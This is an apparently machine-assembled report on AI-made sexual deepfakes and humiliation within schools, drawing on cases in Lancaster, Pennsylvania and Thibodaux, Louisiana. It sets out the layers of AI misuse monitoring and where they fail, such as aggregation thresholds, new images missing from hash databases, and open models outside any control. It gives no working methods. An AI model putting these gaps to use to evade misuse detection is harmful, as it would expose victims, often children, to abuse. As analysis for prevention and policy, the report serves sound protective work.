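# AI-enabled harm inside small social groups, and why large-scale misuse monitoring misses it

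## What small-group harm is and how AI misuse is monitored

Generative AI tools produce images, voices, songs and text, and many of them accept a photograph or recording of a real person. Some people use them to humiliate somebody they know. Small-group harm is harm to a person through content that circulates mainly among people who know them, such as those in their class, school or workplace. The audience may be only a few dozen people, and the content may never reach the open internet. Companies that run large AI services look for misuse partly by searching all their users' activity for patterns that are frequent, growing or coordinated, and a single fake picture of one pupil doesn't fit any of those patterns.

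Small-group harm takes three main forms. The first is the sexual deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person as nude or in a sexual act without their consent. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a nudification tool (an app or site that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) on pictures of female classmates and shared the results in messaging groups. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* notes that teachers are targets too. The second form is non-sexual humiliation, such as an AI-generated pop song about a boy's stammer shared in his class chat. The third is the fabricated rumour or recording, such as a cloned voice that makes a teacher seem to insult pupils.

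Far more is on record about the first form than about the other two. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, including Almendralejo. They put 316 under sexualisation and none under defamation or impersonation. Each incident got only one code for the harm to the individual child, so the counts hide some overlap between harms. Jiao and colleagues also warn that public reporting favours acute events with a legal aspect, so a cruel song in a group chat would rarely be included.

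*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how the images are shared. It draws on interviews with ten adults in Australia who had made or shared sexual deepfakes and fifteen who had been victims. Most commonly, the perpetrators sent the images by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends. One put pictures of an ex-partner into personal WhatsApp groups, some with up to 50 people. The interviews also include a man who used WhatsApp groups at his workplace, and a group that included the victim's adult daughter. We can't estimate how common each route is from 25 volunteers. Some of the images also ended up on pornography sites, so the word "mainly" matters in the definition.

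### Why a small audience can do more damage than a large one

The number of people who see abusive content is a poor guide to how bad a case is. It matters more how large a part those people play in the victim's life. A stranger who scrolls past a fake nude of a fifteen-year-old will never meet her, but the thirty people in her class will see her the next morning, and they decide who she eats lunch with.

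Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) used the same interviews in *There is nothing fake about the harm* to describe what this is like for adults. A woman in a small town told them her mother had started getting messages about the images. She worked with children and was afraid somebody would report her. She also said that not knowing who had seen the image was as bad as the image itself, and she stopped using social WhatsApp groups.

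Research on bullying helps explain why onlookers matter so much. *Participants' Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds* describes four roles into which Salmivalli and colleagues sorted bystanders. Assistants follow the bully's lead and join in, reinforcers laugh or shout encouragement, outsiders stay neutral, and defenders take the victim's side. On this view, bullying is a group process in which the bully gets attention or status from the people watching, while their laughter can leave the victim isolated and with lower self-esteem. Similarly, a man in the Australian interviews said that his friends were in awe of his sexual deepfakes and asked how he had made them, and that nobody told him not to send them.

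Two of the studies reviewed in *Bystander Roles in Cyberbullying* found that most onlookers do nothing. They classed a little over 60% of adolescents as outsiders, 25 to 30% as defenders, and roughly a tenth as reinforcers or assistants. Another study in the same review counted more than half as defenders, so the figures depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. *Virtuous personality and bystander defending behavior among college students* cites a finding that about 57% of bullies stop within ten seconds when somebody steps in. That is encouraging for bullying on a playground, but less so for a shared picture, because stopping the sender doesn't delete the copies on other people's phones.

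There is also evidence that bullying can hurt more where it is rare. Yun and Juvonen (2020), in *Navigating the Healthy Context Paradox*, studied 1,373 adolescents in 54 South Korean classrooms. Their results fit earlier findings that victims are worse off psychologically in classrooms with less victimisation overall. Hoffmann, Basa and Kollár (2026), in *When healthy classrooms hurt*, link this to friendship and status, with the few remaining victims becoming more isolated. A system that ranks problems by how often they occur may therefore underrate the harm bullying does where it is rare.

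Adolescents rate public bullying as worse than private bullying. *To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene* (Arató, Németh and Macaulay, 2026) found this among 314 Hungarian students, who also rated visual attacks as worse than written ones. *Coping with Public and Private Face-to-Face and Cyber Victimization among Adolescents* (Wright, Wachs and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study that also found public bullying was rated worse, though the effects were small. But bullying described as "public" can still be small-group harm. In the questionnaire that Wright and colleagues used, the public face-to-face scenario has a classmate saying something humiliating at school in front of everyone, while in the private one nobody else is around.

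The Hungarian result is harder to dismiss, because the students also rated semi-public incidents and still found the public ones most severe. However, the scenarios were invented and did not vary whether the onlookers knew the victim. A bigger audience probably does make things worse if everything else stays the same, but a classroom differs from a crowd of strangers in many other ways, including whether the victim has to face the viewers in person. *Adolescent Interpersonal Behaviours and Mental Health Across Two Swedish Cohorts* cites research in which online victimisation alone did not add to anxiety and depression, compared with online and in-person victimisation together.

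### Deception harm and depiction harm

Deception harm occurs because people believe a fabrication is real. For example, a parent hears a faked recording of a teacher using a slur, believes it, and demands that the school dismiss the teacher. Depiction harm occurs even when everyone knows the content is fake. For example, students pass around a fake nude of a girl in their class. They all know an app made it, but she still has to sit among people who have looked at it.

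Philosophers have drawn a related line. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) separates epistemic harms, meaning damage to what people know or are able to know, from harms such as emotional distress and a lost reputation. It is less obvious why the person in the picture has a complaint if nobody is fooled, given that the act never took place. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, considers two common answers and rejects both as incomplete:

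- **Defamation.** This requires that the image makes the person look depraved or ridiculous. A false picture of someone as a victim of abuse does not do that, and yet it clearly wrongs them.
- **Privacy.** The original photograph may have been public and had nothing sexual in it, and the sexual part is invented. Nobody has intruded on the person's actual private life.

Benn argues that sexual deepfakes are wrong because the people depicted have not consented to them. Agreeing to a sexual act is different from agreeing to a picture of it, which is why a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs a couple who consented to the sex. Sexual images therefore need separate consent. For photographs, this is partly because the person is identifiable, and a deepfake usually keeps them identifiable. The argument does not depend on anyone being deceived or on any measurable effect on the victim.

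People also seem to suffer from fake images of themselves. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that victims experience humiliation, anxiety and loss of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic. Yet image-abuse law in England and Wales left out sexual deepfakes before 2023. Flynn and colleagues point out that the reason given was that a fake image does less harm.

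A single image can cause both kinds of harm. One woman in the Australian interviews found that somebody had opened an account in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content, and put her face on another woman's body. Her manager followed the page and assumed it was her side business. Other victims said that having to prove an image was fake was a burden on top of the original violation.

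The distinction matters because warning labels work by changing what viewers believe, so they can do little about depiction harm. They also have limited effect against deception. Clark and Lewandowsky (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026) told 75 people that a video was a deepfake and then showed it to them. In the video, a fictional local official seems to admit taking a bribe. Afterwards, 52 of the 75 agreed the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In a control group of 100, who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out, only 12 did so. Two further experiments found similar shares, 45% and 50%, among viewers who knew the video was fake.

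Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the participants were judging a character in a made-up story, and some may have treated the video as part of the plot. But a later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also found only a modest effect from a warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the point to communities, where exposing an image as fake may not restore a person's standing.

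### The layers of monitoring

There are six points at which somebody could notice that a person is using AI to hurt someone, ranging roughly from when the person makes the request to when the content is already circulating.

| Layer | What it takes as input | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The user's request, with any photograph attached | The AI company |
| Classifiers on single requests and outputs | One message, one uploaded image or one finished output | The AI company |
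| Review of accounts | The activity of one user over time | The AI company's software, then its staff |
| Pattern-finding across all users | Conversations from the whole user base | The AI company's analysts |
| Matching of known images | The fingerprint of an image and a database of fingerprints | AI companies and the platforms where people share images |
| User reports | A complaint from someone who has seen the content | The AI company, the platform, a school or the police |

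Only the first two layers can stop an image from being made. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for an image generator, describes both. A language model checks each request against the company's policy, and the system refuses requests that break it before they reach the generator. A second model then monitors what goes into the generator and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This second model acts as a classifier, a program that scores how likely a single item, such as a message or an image, is to break a rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that, besides refusing, the company can respond to a classifier's score by adding instructions that steer its model's answer or by taking action against the account.

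Account review examines one user's activity over time. To monitor use of a version of its model that operates a computer, Anthropic used software that summarises activity in stages and picks out users who may be doing harm. Staff then review those users and act if they confirm a violation. A pupil who makes a single picture leaves very little history to summarise.

The fourth layer is population-scale monitoring, which analyses activity across a service's whole user base for frequent, growing or coordinated patterns. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, which the company uses partly to detect coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Such a system may have an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of accounts or conversations that a pattern must reach before an analyst sees it.

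Image matching usually relies on a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Anthropic, for instance, checks hashes of user-uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material. A new fake isn't in any database, so hash matching can only help after someone finds the image and submits it.

OpenAI offers reporting tools for its video app Sora and keeps an internal search that can trace a video or its sound back to the app, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. All of this, including user reports, depends on somebody in the group speaking up, and the bystander research suggests that most members won't.

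All the layers in this list share two gaps. First, a layer exists only where an operator has chosen to build it. The operator of a nudification tool sells what the first two layers would block, and once someone has downloaded an open model, no central authority can restrict its use, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out. Second, the victim may not be a user. As Jiao and colleagues observe, controls that depend on who the user is could not have protected the girls in Almendralejo, who never used the app.

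### How to judge a detector

Any layer that flags content automatically will flag some harmless items and miss some harmful ones, and four measures describe how many of these mistakes it makes. Suppose a school's pupils share 1,000 images in a week and 10 of them are abusive.

- **Base rate** is the share of all items that really are abusive, before any detector is applied. Here it is 1%.
- **Recall** is the share of abusive items that the detector flags. If it flags 8 of the 10, recall is 80%.
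- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If it flags 99 of the 990 harmless images, the rate is 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are abusive. The detector has flagged 107 images and 8 of them are abusive, so precision is about 7%.

This detector finds most of the abuse, but more than nine in ten of the images it flags are false positives. If abuse were rarer, its precision would be even lower at the same recall and false-positive rate. Each wrong flag also means that somebody looks at a private picture or a pupil has to answer for something harmless. We should therefore ask of every case which of the six layers could have caught it, and how the same check would have burdened everyone else whose messages and pictures went through it.

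## Lancaster Country Day School and the anonymous tip

Lancaster Country Day School is a private school in Pennsylvania with about 225 students in its four upper grades. In 2023 and 2024, two boys there used an AI application to make about 350 sexual images of girls they knew. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that the boys were 14 at the time and took the girls' pictures from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls. The case is unusually well documented for one involving children because the boys admitted what they had done and the court held the final hearing in public.

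The boys shared the images with each other on Discord, a messaging platform. In November 2023 one of them sent an image to a different chat room of other students at the school. Prosecutors think this was a mistake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*. That month somebody contacted Safe2Say Something, the state Attorney General's anonymous tip line for school safety.

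The office passes such tips to police or school staff. Its spokesperson confirmed in WHYY's *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school* that it had passed this one on, and the tip reached the school. The head of school later told police that the suspect had denied the allegations. The school did not contact the police, and the boys kept making images until May 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates*.

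Police learned of the images from parents that May. One mother picked her daughter up from school, found her crying, and heard that naked pictures of the girl were at school. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she had warned the principal she would call the police if the school didn't. In August, about nine months after the tip, investigators used a search warrant to seize an iPhone linked to a 15-year-old.

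Police first identified 22 victims, and by early November 2024 they had identified 46, according to Government Technology's *Parents to Sue Pennsylvania School District Over Deepfakes*. Most of the upper school walked out in protest that month. The head of school and the president of the board left about a week later, after parents began legal action.

### The charges, the sentence and the conflicting numbers

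In December 2024 prosecutors charged both boys in the juvenile system. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office listed 59 counts of sexual abuse of children against one of them, and 59 counts of each of several related offences, such as possession of child pornography. In March 2026 the boys admitted to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour.

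Press reports give several different totals for this case, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 347 | Images and videos that police found |
| About 350 | Apparently the same total, rounded |
| 60 | Victims whom police had identified by December 2024 |
| 59 | Victims in that group who were under 18, and the counts of sexual abuse of children against each boy |
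| 48 | Victims in that group who were students at the school |

There were 59 children and 59 counts, which suggests that prosecutors brought one count per child, regardless of how many images the boys had made of her. WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026) says the boys admitted making 59 images, but 59 is probably the number of counts, since police had found 347 files. There may be more than 60 victims, because Scolforo mentions others who had not been identified by March 2026.

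On 25 March 2026 the judge gave each boy six months of probation and 60 hours of community service. He also barred them from contacting the victims and ordered $12,000 in restitution. If they stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years. The judge said that adults would probably have gone to state prison for the same acts, and that he had not heard either boy apologise.

More than 100 students and parents came to the hearing. Victims described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and a loss of trust. One said that all her friends had changed schools and that she had needed trauma therapy just to walk around her neighbourhood. These are mostly depiction harms, since the students who spoke knew the images were fake. But the families also fear deception later. A mother quoted in Fortune's *AI porn scandal targeting underage girls rocks Pennsylvania school*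 (2025) worried that the pictures could resurface when her daughter applied to college or looked for a job, among people who couldn't tell they were fake.

A defence lawyer said the case had raised interesting legal issues that another court would have to decide. One may be how older law applied to these images, since Pennsylvania's law explicitly criminalising AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect only in late December 2024, after the boys had stopped. The boys admitted the charges, so the question never went to trial.

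### What the families allege and how the school answers

In June 2026 a group of the girls and their parents sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court (Varona, 2026, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). They filed a second amended complaint on 23 November 2026. *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises that complaint and stresses that it contains only the families' side, with no findings by a court.

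The plaintiffs are now 13 students and 18 parents. They allege that the school did little to investigate the tip beyond interviewing the accused boy, who denied it. According to the complaint, staff didn't interview other students, look at any devices or tell the parents of girls who might be affected. The complaint also alleges that the school later obstructed the police, for example by withholding a yearbook, and that an administrator told parents "boys will be boys."

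The families' claims against the school include negligence and a breach of Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in federally funded education programmes. Their Title IX claim is that the school showed "deliberate indifference", meaning roughly that it knew of sexual harassment between students and failed to respond reasonably.

The school moved to dismiss an earlier version of the suit in July 2026. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argues that law enforcement already had the tip because Safe2Say belongs to the Attorney General's office, which counts as law enforcement and could have investigated the matter or referred it to local police. The school also says it investigated on its own and reported the findings to the Attorney General in December 2023.

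If that is right, it is misleading to say that the school simply kept the tip to itself. But a tip can still stall when two institutions know about it. The Attorney General's office had sent the tip out for review, and the school sent back the result. If that review rested mainly on the boy's denial, as the families allege, the office would have learned very little from it. A school also can't get a warrant and take a phone, as the police did in August.

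The District Attorney found that no school employee had committed a crime by failing to report. This contradicts the parents' lawyer, who had written to the board in November 2024 that the head of school was legally required to go to the police. The finding does not settle the civil case, since a school can be negligent without breaking the reporting law.

### The gap in Pennsylvania's reporting law

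The District Attorney's finding follows from how Pennsylvania defines child abuse. Teachers and many other adults who work with children are mandated reporters, who commit an offence if they wilfully fail to report suspected abuse. They report to ChildLine, the state's hotline. But that definition generally excludes harm that one child does to another.

Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026), which amends the exceptions, lists the existing ones as rape, involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, sexual assault, aggravated indecent assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. All of these are physical acts. A teacher who learned that a boy had exposed himself to a classmate therefore had to report it, but did not have to report that he had made nude pictures of dozens of classmates.

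As introduced in April 2026, the bill closed the gap in two ways. It added unlawful dissemination of intimate images and sexual abuse of children to the list of exceptions. It also created a separate duty to report whenever a mandated reporter has reasonable cause to suspect that child sexual abuse material exists, including AI-generated material, whether or not a minor made it. The state's Department of Human Services must then send a copy of the report to law enforcement, so the school no longer decides whether to involve the police.

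This is now law, though it is not yet in force. The state Senate unanimously passed a similar bill in November 2025, and Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House* reports that the House passed its bill unanimously in May 2026. The House Democrats cite the Lancaster images and a 2025 case in Bucks County, where two middle school students made images of 12 girls and the matter again went unreported. The governor signed the bill, with provisions of the Senate bill included, in October 2026, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026) reports that it takes effect 90 days after signing, which means January 2027.

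The new law would probably have changed what happened in November 2023, because a tip about a student making nude images of classmates looks like reasonable cause to suspect that such images exist. A head of school who believes a boy's denial could still decide that there is no reasonable cause, although the bill's sponsor, Nikki Rivera, has said that it leaves reporters no guesswork about whether the child meant to do it or whether the image is real. The wording may also cover much less serious cases, such as a nude picture that a 16-year-old took of herself and sent to a boyfriend. The law as signed also makes hazing reportable, but hazing normally means mistreating people as a condition of joining or staying in a group such as a team, so a school that hears about a cruel AI-generated song would probably have no new duty to report it.

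### Which layers could have caught it

The AI company had the best chance to stop the images. The boys started from innocent photographs, but their requests and the resulting images were not innocent. A classifier that checks finished images only has to detect a nude picture of somebody who looks like a child, which doesn't require information about who the girl is or how the user knows her. There is almost no legitimate reason to make such a picture with a general image generator, so blocking them would place little burden on other users. A model that refused the request would have acted even earlier, before the image was generated.

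There were also about 350 opportunities to catch the misuse. The boys continued for at least six months, so if they mostly used one service, their account history would have stood out to anyone who reviewed it.

It isn't publicly known which service or services the boys used. The families are suing "John Doe AI Companies 1-10" and hope to learn the companies' names through the court process. They allege that the platforms lacked adequate age checks, moderation and reporting of child sexual abuse material, but only "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove later. If the boys used a nudification tool, its operator had no reason to have such safeguards. (Three teenagers in Tennessee made a related complaint in March 2026 against a named company, Elon Musk's xAI.)

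Population-scale monitoring would have been much less useful. Two boys would fall below almost any aggregation threshold. An analyst might well notice that many people on a service were asking for nude versions of ordinary photographs, and the company could then block such requests for everyone. That would have helped the girls if it had happened before November 2023. But a summary of requests from many users would not show the analyst that two of those users came from the same school and were targeting the same sixty people.

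Matching against known images couldn't have found these images when the boys first shared them, but now that police have the files, it could help detect them if they resurface. Discord could in principle have run a classifier on the images as the boys sent them. That would have meant scanning a very large number of private messages from people who had done nothing wrong, and even a low false-positive rate would have left many of those messages wrongly flagged. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that Discord or an AI company raised an alarm.

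Both known detections came from people. Somebody used the tip line in November 2023, the same month as the image, and parents went to the police in May 2024. The bystander research suggests that most members of a chat room will do nothing, but a tip line works even if only one person reports.

This was partly luck. The two boys were the only people in the original Discord conversation, so no bystander could report anything until one of them sent an image to the wrong place. If he had been more careful, the girls might have had to wait much longer. Once the tip existed, nobody acted on it. It is unclear how many of the 347 files the boys made after November 2023, and therefore how many a quick call to the police would have prevented. The mother who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer believes it was hundreds.

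A tip line can also harm innocent people. Anyone can make an anonymous accusation, and a boy who has done nothing may be called to the head's office or have police come to his home and ask for his phone. That risk is a reason to check a tip properly, for instance by talking to more than one student. It doesn't justify stopping when the boy denies the accusation, because a guilty boy would deny it too.

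### Whether the girls were wronged before they knew

Many of these girls did not know about the images for months. Police identified only 22 victims at first, and it took more than a year after the tip for the count to reach 60, so some girls presumably found out very late. This raises the question of whether the boys had wronged them even before they found out.

One could argue that the images did no harm until the girls found out about them. A girl whose picture only two boys had seen slept and studied as usual. The anxiety attacks and the trouble with schoolwork started when she found out. Finding out was also an ordeal, because detectives asked victims and parents to identify faces in the images. The mother who spoke to AFP, the news agency behind the Fortune article, remembered a stack of printouts a foot and a half high.

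But the girls were distressed because they had learned that something bad had already been going on. If nothing bad had happened until they heard about it, they would have had nothing to be distressed about. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the same point about betrayal, which hurts to discover because being betrayed was already bad. This argument doesn't show how much of the harm came before the discovery, and most of it may have come afterwards.

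On Benn's view, sexual deepfakes are wrong because the person depicted has not consented, so each image wronged the girl it depicted as soon as the boys made it. It is harder to say whether it also harmed her at that point. Her standing with other people could change without her noticing, as when classmates in the chat room saw the picture and she did not yet know why they were looking at her.

Ignorance can also lead people to trust the wrong person. One victim told the court that girls had confided in one of the boys about their pain, and that he had responded with "fake empathy". The girls knew about the images by then, but nobody yet knew that he had helped make them. Talking to him may have made the girls feel better, but it still seems clear that it was bad for them, since they were sharing their most private feelings with someone who had caused those feelings.

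Even if the harm begins only when a girl finds out about the images, a school that keeps a tip from parents protects her only if she never finds out, which is unlikely when the images are on her classmates' phones. A girl who knows can take down her photographs, ask for help and choose more carefully whom she talks to. There is a case for waiting until police have worked out who is in the images, because warning every family would also frighten girls who aren't in them. But that justifies only a short delay, and only if somebody has called the police.

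Police had still not identified some of the victims in March 2026, and those victims may never learn what the boys did. If consent is what matters, the boys wronged them as much as they wronged the girls who spoke in court.

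## Sixth Ward Middle School and the disappearing messages

At Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, the adults had about seven hours to act on a tip, compared with months in Lancaster. On the morning of 26 August 2025, girls reported that classmates were sharing AI-made nude images of them. The adults found no image that day. In the afternoon one of the girls, who was 13, hit a boy on the school bus, and the school expelled her.

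### The school day

*13-year-old girl attacked a boy showing an AI-generated nude image of her* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) gives the fullest account of the day, based partly on a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing. At about 7 a.m. the girl went with two friends, one of them nearly in tears, to the guidance counsellor. She had come to support them and didn't yet realise there were images of her too. The girls hadn't seen the images, but boys at school had talked about them. They accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making the images and spreading them on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them, and possibly on TikTok.

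The sheriff and the school superintendent later said in a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, 2025), that school administrators and the deputy assigned to the school began investigating immediately, interviewed several students and contacted parents. No student took responsibility, and the deputy searched social media and found nothing. The girl's father spoke to the counsellor that morning and says he was led to believe it was all hearsay.

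The deputy may have been looking in the wrong place. WBRZ's *Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office shares update on investigation into AI nude images* (2025) quotes the initial police report, in which the girls describe a "Tik Tok" video of their faces on nude bodies. A search can find a public video but not a private Snapchat message, even before the message disappears.

The teasing continued, and more girls reported that they were victims. In the afternoon the 13-year-old went back to the counsellor and asked to call her father, but she says she was told no. Louisiana Radio Network reported that one of her lawyers told the school board that staff saw no need to involve parents at that point. This account doesn't necessarily contradict the joint statement, since the counsellor had already contacted her father. The girl texted her sister that nobody was handling it.

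The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still found no pictures. About 15 minutes later the girl got on the bus, where she said a boy was showing the images to a friend. A photo from the bus supports her account, and the superintendent later said that the bus video showed at least six students circulating the images. She slapped the boy, hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing this. Two classmates then hit him, and she climbed over a seat, punched him and stomped on him. Officials had not confirmed that he was the first to display the image on the bus, according to the local radio station KPEL.

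### How the police found the images

Somebody posted a video of the fight on Facebook, where many users demanded punishment for the students who had hit the boy. In response to the video, deputies took statements and obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts. They found AI-generated nude images of eight girls at the school and two adults.

Official accounts leave it slightly unclear when the police began to investigate the images. According to the joint statement, an inquiry into the fight "pivoted" to the images once deputies had found them. Three days before that statement, in Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025), the sheriff had said that detectives opened an investigation on 26 August because of the reported images. Both accounts may be true, but according to officials, the warrants came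 only after the fight.

Detectives charged the first boy on 15 September with ten counts of unlawful dissemination of images created by artificial intelligence. The images showed ten people, so this looks like one count per person, as in Lancaster. A second boy faced identical charges in December. The sheriff decided not to pursue charges against the girl, citing the "totality of the circumstances".

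A school district panel, however, expelled the girl at a disciplinary hearing on the day the first boy was charged. The district had sought to expel her for 89 school days, a full semester, and sent her to an alternative school. On 5 November the school board let her return immediately, and she was back on 7 November. Louisiana Radio Network reports that the board reduced the expulsion to a suspension for the time she had already missed, but KPEL reports that the expulsion stays on her record. She remained on probation until 29 January 2026, with no dances, sports or other extracurricular activities.

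In November 2025 her family said it planned to sue the district in federal court. It is unclear whether it has done so.

### Why a missing image proved so little

At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy hadn't checked the boy's phone and why the boy was allowed on her bus. "Kids lie a lot," the principal answered, adding that as far as she knew there were no pictures at 2 p.m. Her doubt had some basis, since the girls were repeating what others had told them and false rumours do spread in middle schools.

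But failing to find something is good evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose the principal thought at 7 a.m. that there was a 50% chance the images existed. If they were on a public page, a search might have had a 90% chance of finding them, and an empty search should have lowered her estimate to about 9%. If they were in private messages that vanish, the search might have had a 10% chance, and her estimate should have dropped only to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also produce a large difference. By 2 p.m. she also had reports from more girls, which should have raised her estimate.

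An adult who insists on seeing the image before acting sides by default with whoever shared it. The boys could show it to their friends and keep it from the staff, while the girls had no copy to produce because nobody had sent it to them.

A school shouldn't punish a boy because of a rumour, but this one could have helped the girl that afternoon without punishing anyone. She needed to call her father and go home some other way, or at least to have an adult on the bus. These steps would have done little harm if the rumour had turned out to be false. The officials say they had no reason to delay dismissal, and that the inquiry could wait until morning because nothing suggested physical violence, a standard by which humiliation alone is never urgent.

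Adults may also side with the accused more openly. In October 2026 two young women sued a Utah school district over nude and fake images that boys had shared. They allege that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim.

### Who could see what, and when

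| Time | Pupils | School staff | Snapchat | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 a.m. | Some boys knew of the images; the girls had only heard about them | The girls' report | Any messages passing through its systems, but no known reason to look | Nothing until the girls reached the deputy |
| Morning to 2 p.m. | The teasing, and talk of the images | Interviews, with no confession and no image | The same | An empty search of social media |
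| About 2:15 p.m. | The images, on a phone on the bus | Nothing, although the bus camera was recording | Nothing, if the boy was only holding up his screen | Nothing |
| The following weeks | The fight video on Facebook | The bus video | Any account data that a warrant could reach | Phones, accounts and images of ten people |

Throughout the day, the pupils knew more than any adult, and the police learned the most only after the school had sent everyone home. No victim complained to the company behind the app. Population-scale monitoring would have been no more useful here than in Lancaster.

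Some of the images still existed. The boy on the bus had something to show, and detectives later found images too. The relevant phone was probably in or near the school all day. Staff could have asked the boy for permission to look at it or called his parents in to look with him, and the deputy could have tried to get a warrant. Any of these steps would have intruded on a boy who might have been innocent, but he was only one boy, several girls had named him, and his parents could have been present.

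### Whether the platform could have kept or scanned the messages

If Snapchat had stored every message for a month, detectives with a warrant might have learned who sent the first image. But the girl would still have got on the same bus, since obtaining and examining digital evidence can take weeks or even months, according to the sheriff. A federal requirement that platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, which took effect later, would also have been too slow. Storing every message would also mean keeping everybody's private pictures, including real nudes that teenagers have sent each other, and a single leak could hurt far more people than the boys in Thibodaux did.

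Deletion also helps victims, because a classmate who didn't save the picture loses it when the message vanishes. If the pictures had stayed on recipients' phones by default, the girls would have had better evidence, but more people would have kept their images.

Another option is to save only what a recipient reports, by attaching the picture to the complaint while it is still on the screen. This places almost no burden on other users, but the girls couldn't have used it because they weren't recipients.

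Scanning is more promising in one respect, because it could have blocked an image before any classmate saw it. The app would have needed a classifier, because the images were new. Suppose an app carries 100 million pictures a day and 1,000 of them are sexual deepfakes of classmates. A classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other pictures. More than 99% of its flags would be wrong, and many of the wrongly flagged pictures would probably be intimate ones that adults had sent each other willingly. Blocking a picture automatically is less intrusive than having staff look at it, and detecting nudity on the phone itself could keep the picture from the company, but neither method would have stopped a boy from showing an image on his phone to others on a bus.

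I don't think the case shows that Snapchat should have kept or read everyone's messages. The girls had already told the adults who they suspected was responsible, and checking one phone would have intruded on far fewer people.

### The punishment of the girl who hit back

There is a real case for disciplining her. She hit the boy several times, others joined in after she asked why she was alone, and stomping can cause serious injury. A school that excused this would be telling other victims that they may take revenge, sometimes on the wrong person. Her father told the board that what she did was wrong. The superintendent said that people can be both victims and perpetrators, and that the public had heard a "one-sided story".

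None of this justifies a semester-long expulsion for a girl with no disciplinary record who had asked for help that morning. The attack was still wrong, but the school's failure to protect her makes her less to blame. Her father says she skipped meals at the alternative school and stopped doing her assignments before he got her into therapy for depression and anxiety. The district then wanted to keep her there for another 12 weeks because of the missed work.

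The family's lawyer told CBS News that the boy was never suspended or expelled and instead moved to another school (*Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*). The district says federal privacy law prevents it from discussing any student's discipline, so it may have done more than the public knows.

Much of this is probably because anybody could watch the video of the fight, while finding the images took warrants. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told Hollingsworth and Brook that when adults ignore digital harm, they see only the moment "when the victim finally breaks". The public also reacted to what it could see. In August people on Facebook were angry at the students who fought, and by November, after the expulsion became public, the sheriff was investigating harassing messages and calls, as the Lafourche Parish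 Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Issues Warning about Threats and Harassment* (2025) describes.

### Louisiana's old law and its new one

The boys were charged under Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 6* (2024), which had been in force for about a year. Hollingsworth (2026) writes in *AP report* that the bill's author believes this was the first prosecution under it. The law covers sharing or selling AI-made nude images of a recognisable person, for instance to harass or intimidate. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a $750 fine. The law doesn't cover making or possessing the images, and it exempts the online services used to share them.

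The case led to Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 119* (2026), which the governor signed on 9 June 2026 and which took effect on 1 August. The main changes are:

- **Sharing.** The maximum is now five years in prison if the person shown is under 17, and one year otherwise.
- **Possession.** Having an AI-made nude image of a recognisable person under 17 is now a crime in itself, also with up to five years.
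- **Warnings.** Public school principals must tell pupils from sixth grade upwards about these crimes in the first five days of each school year, and parents must sign a form.

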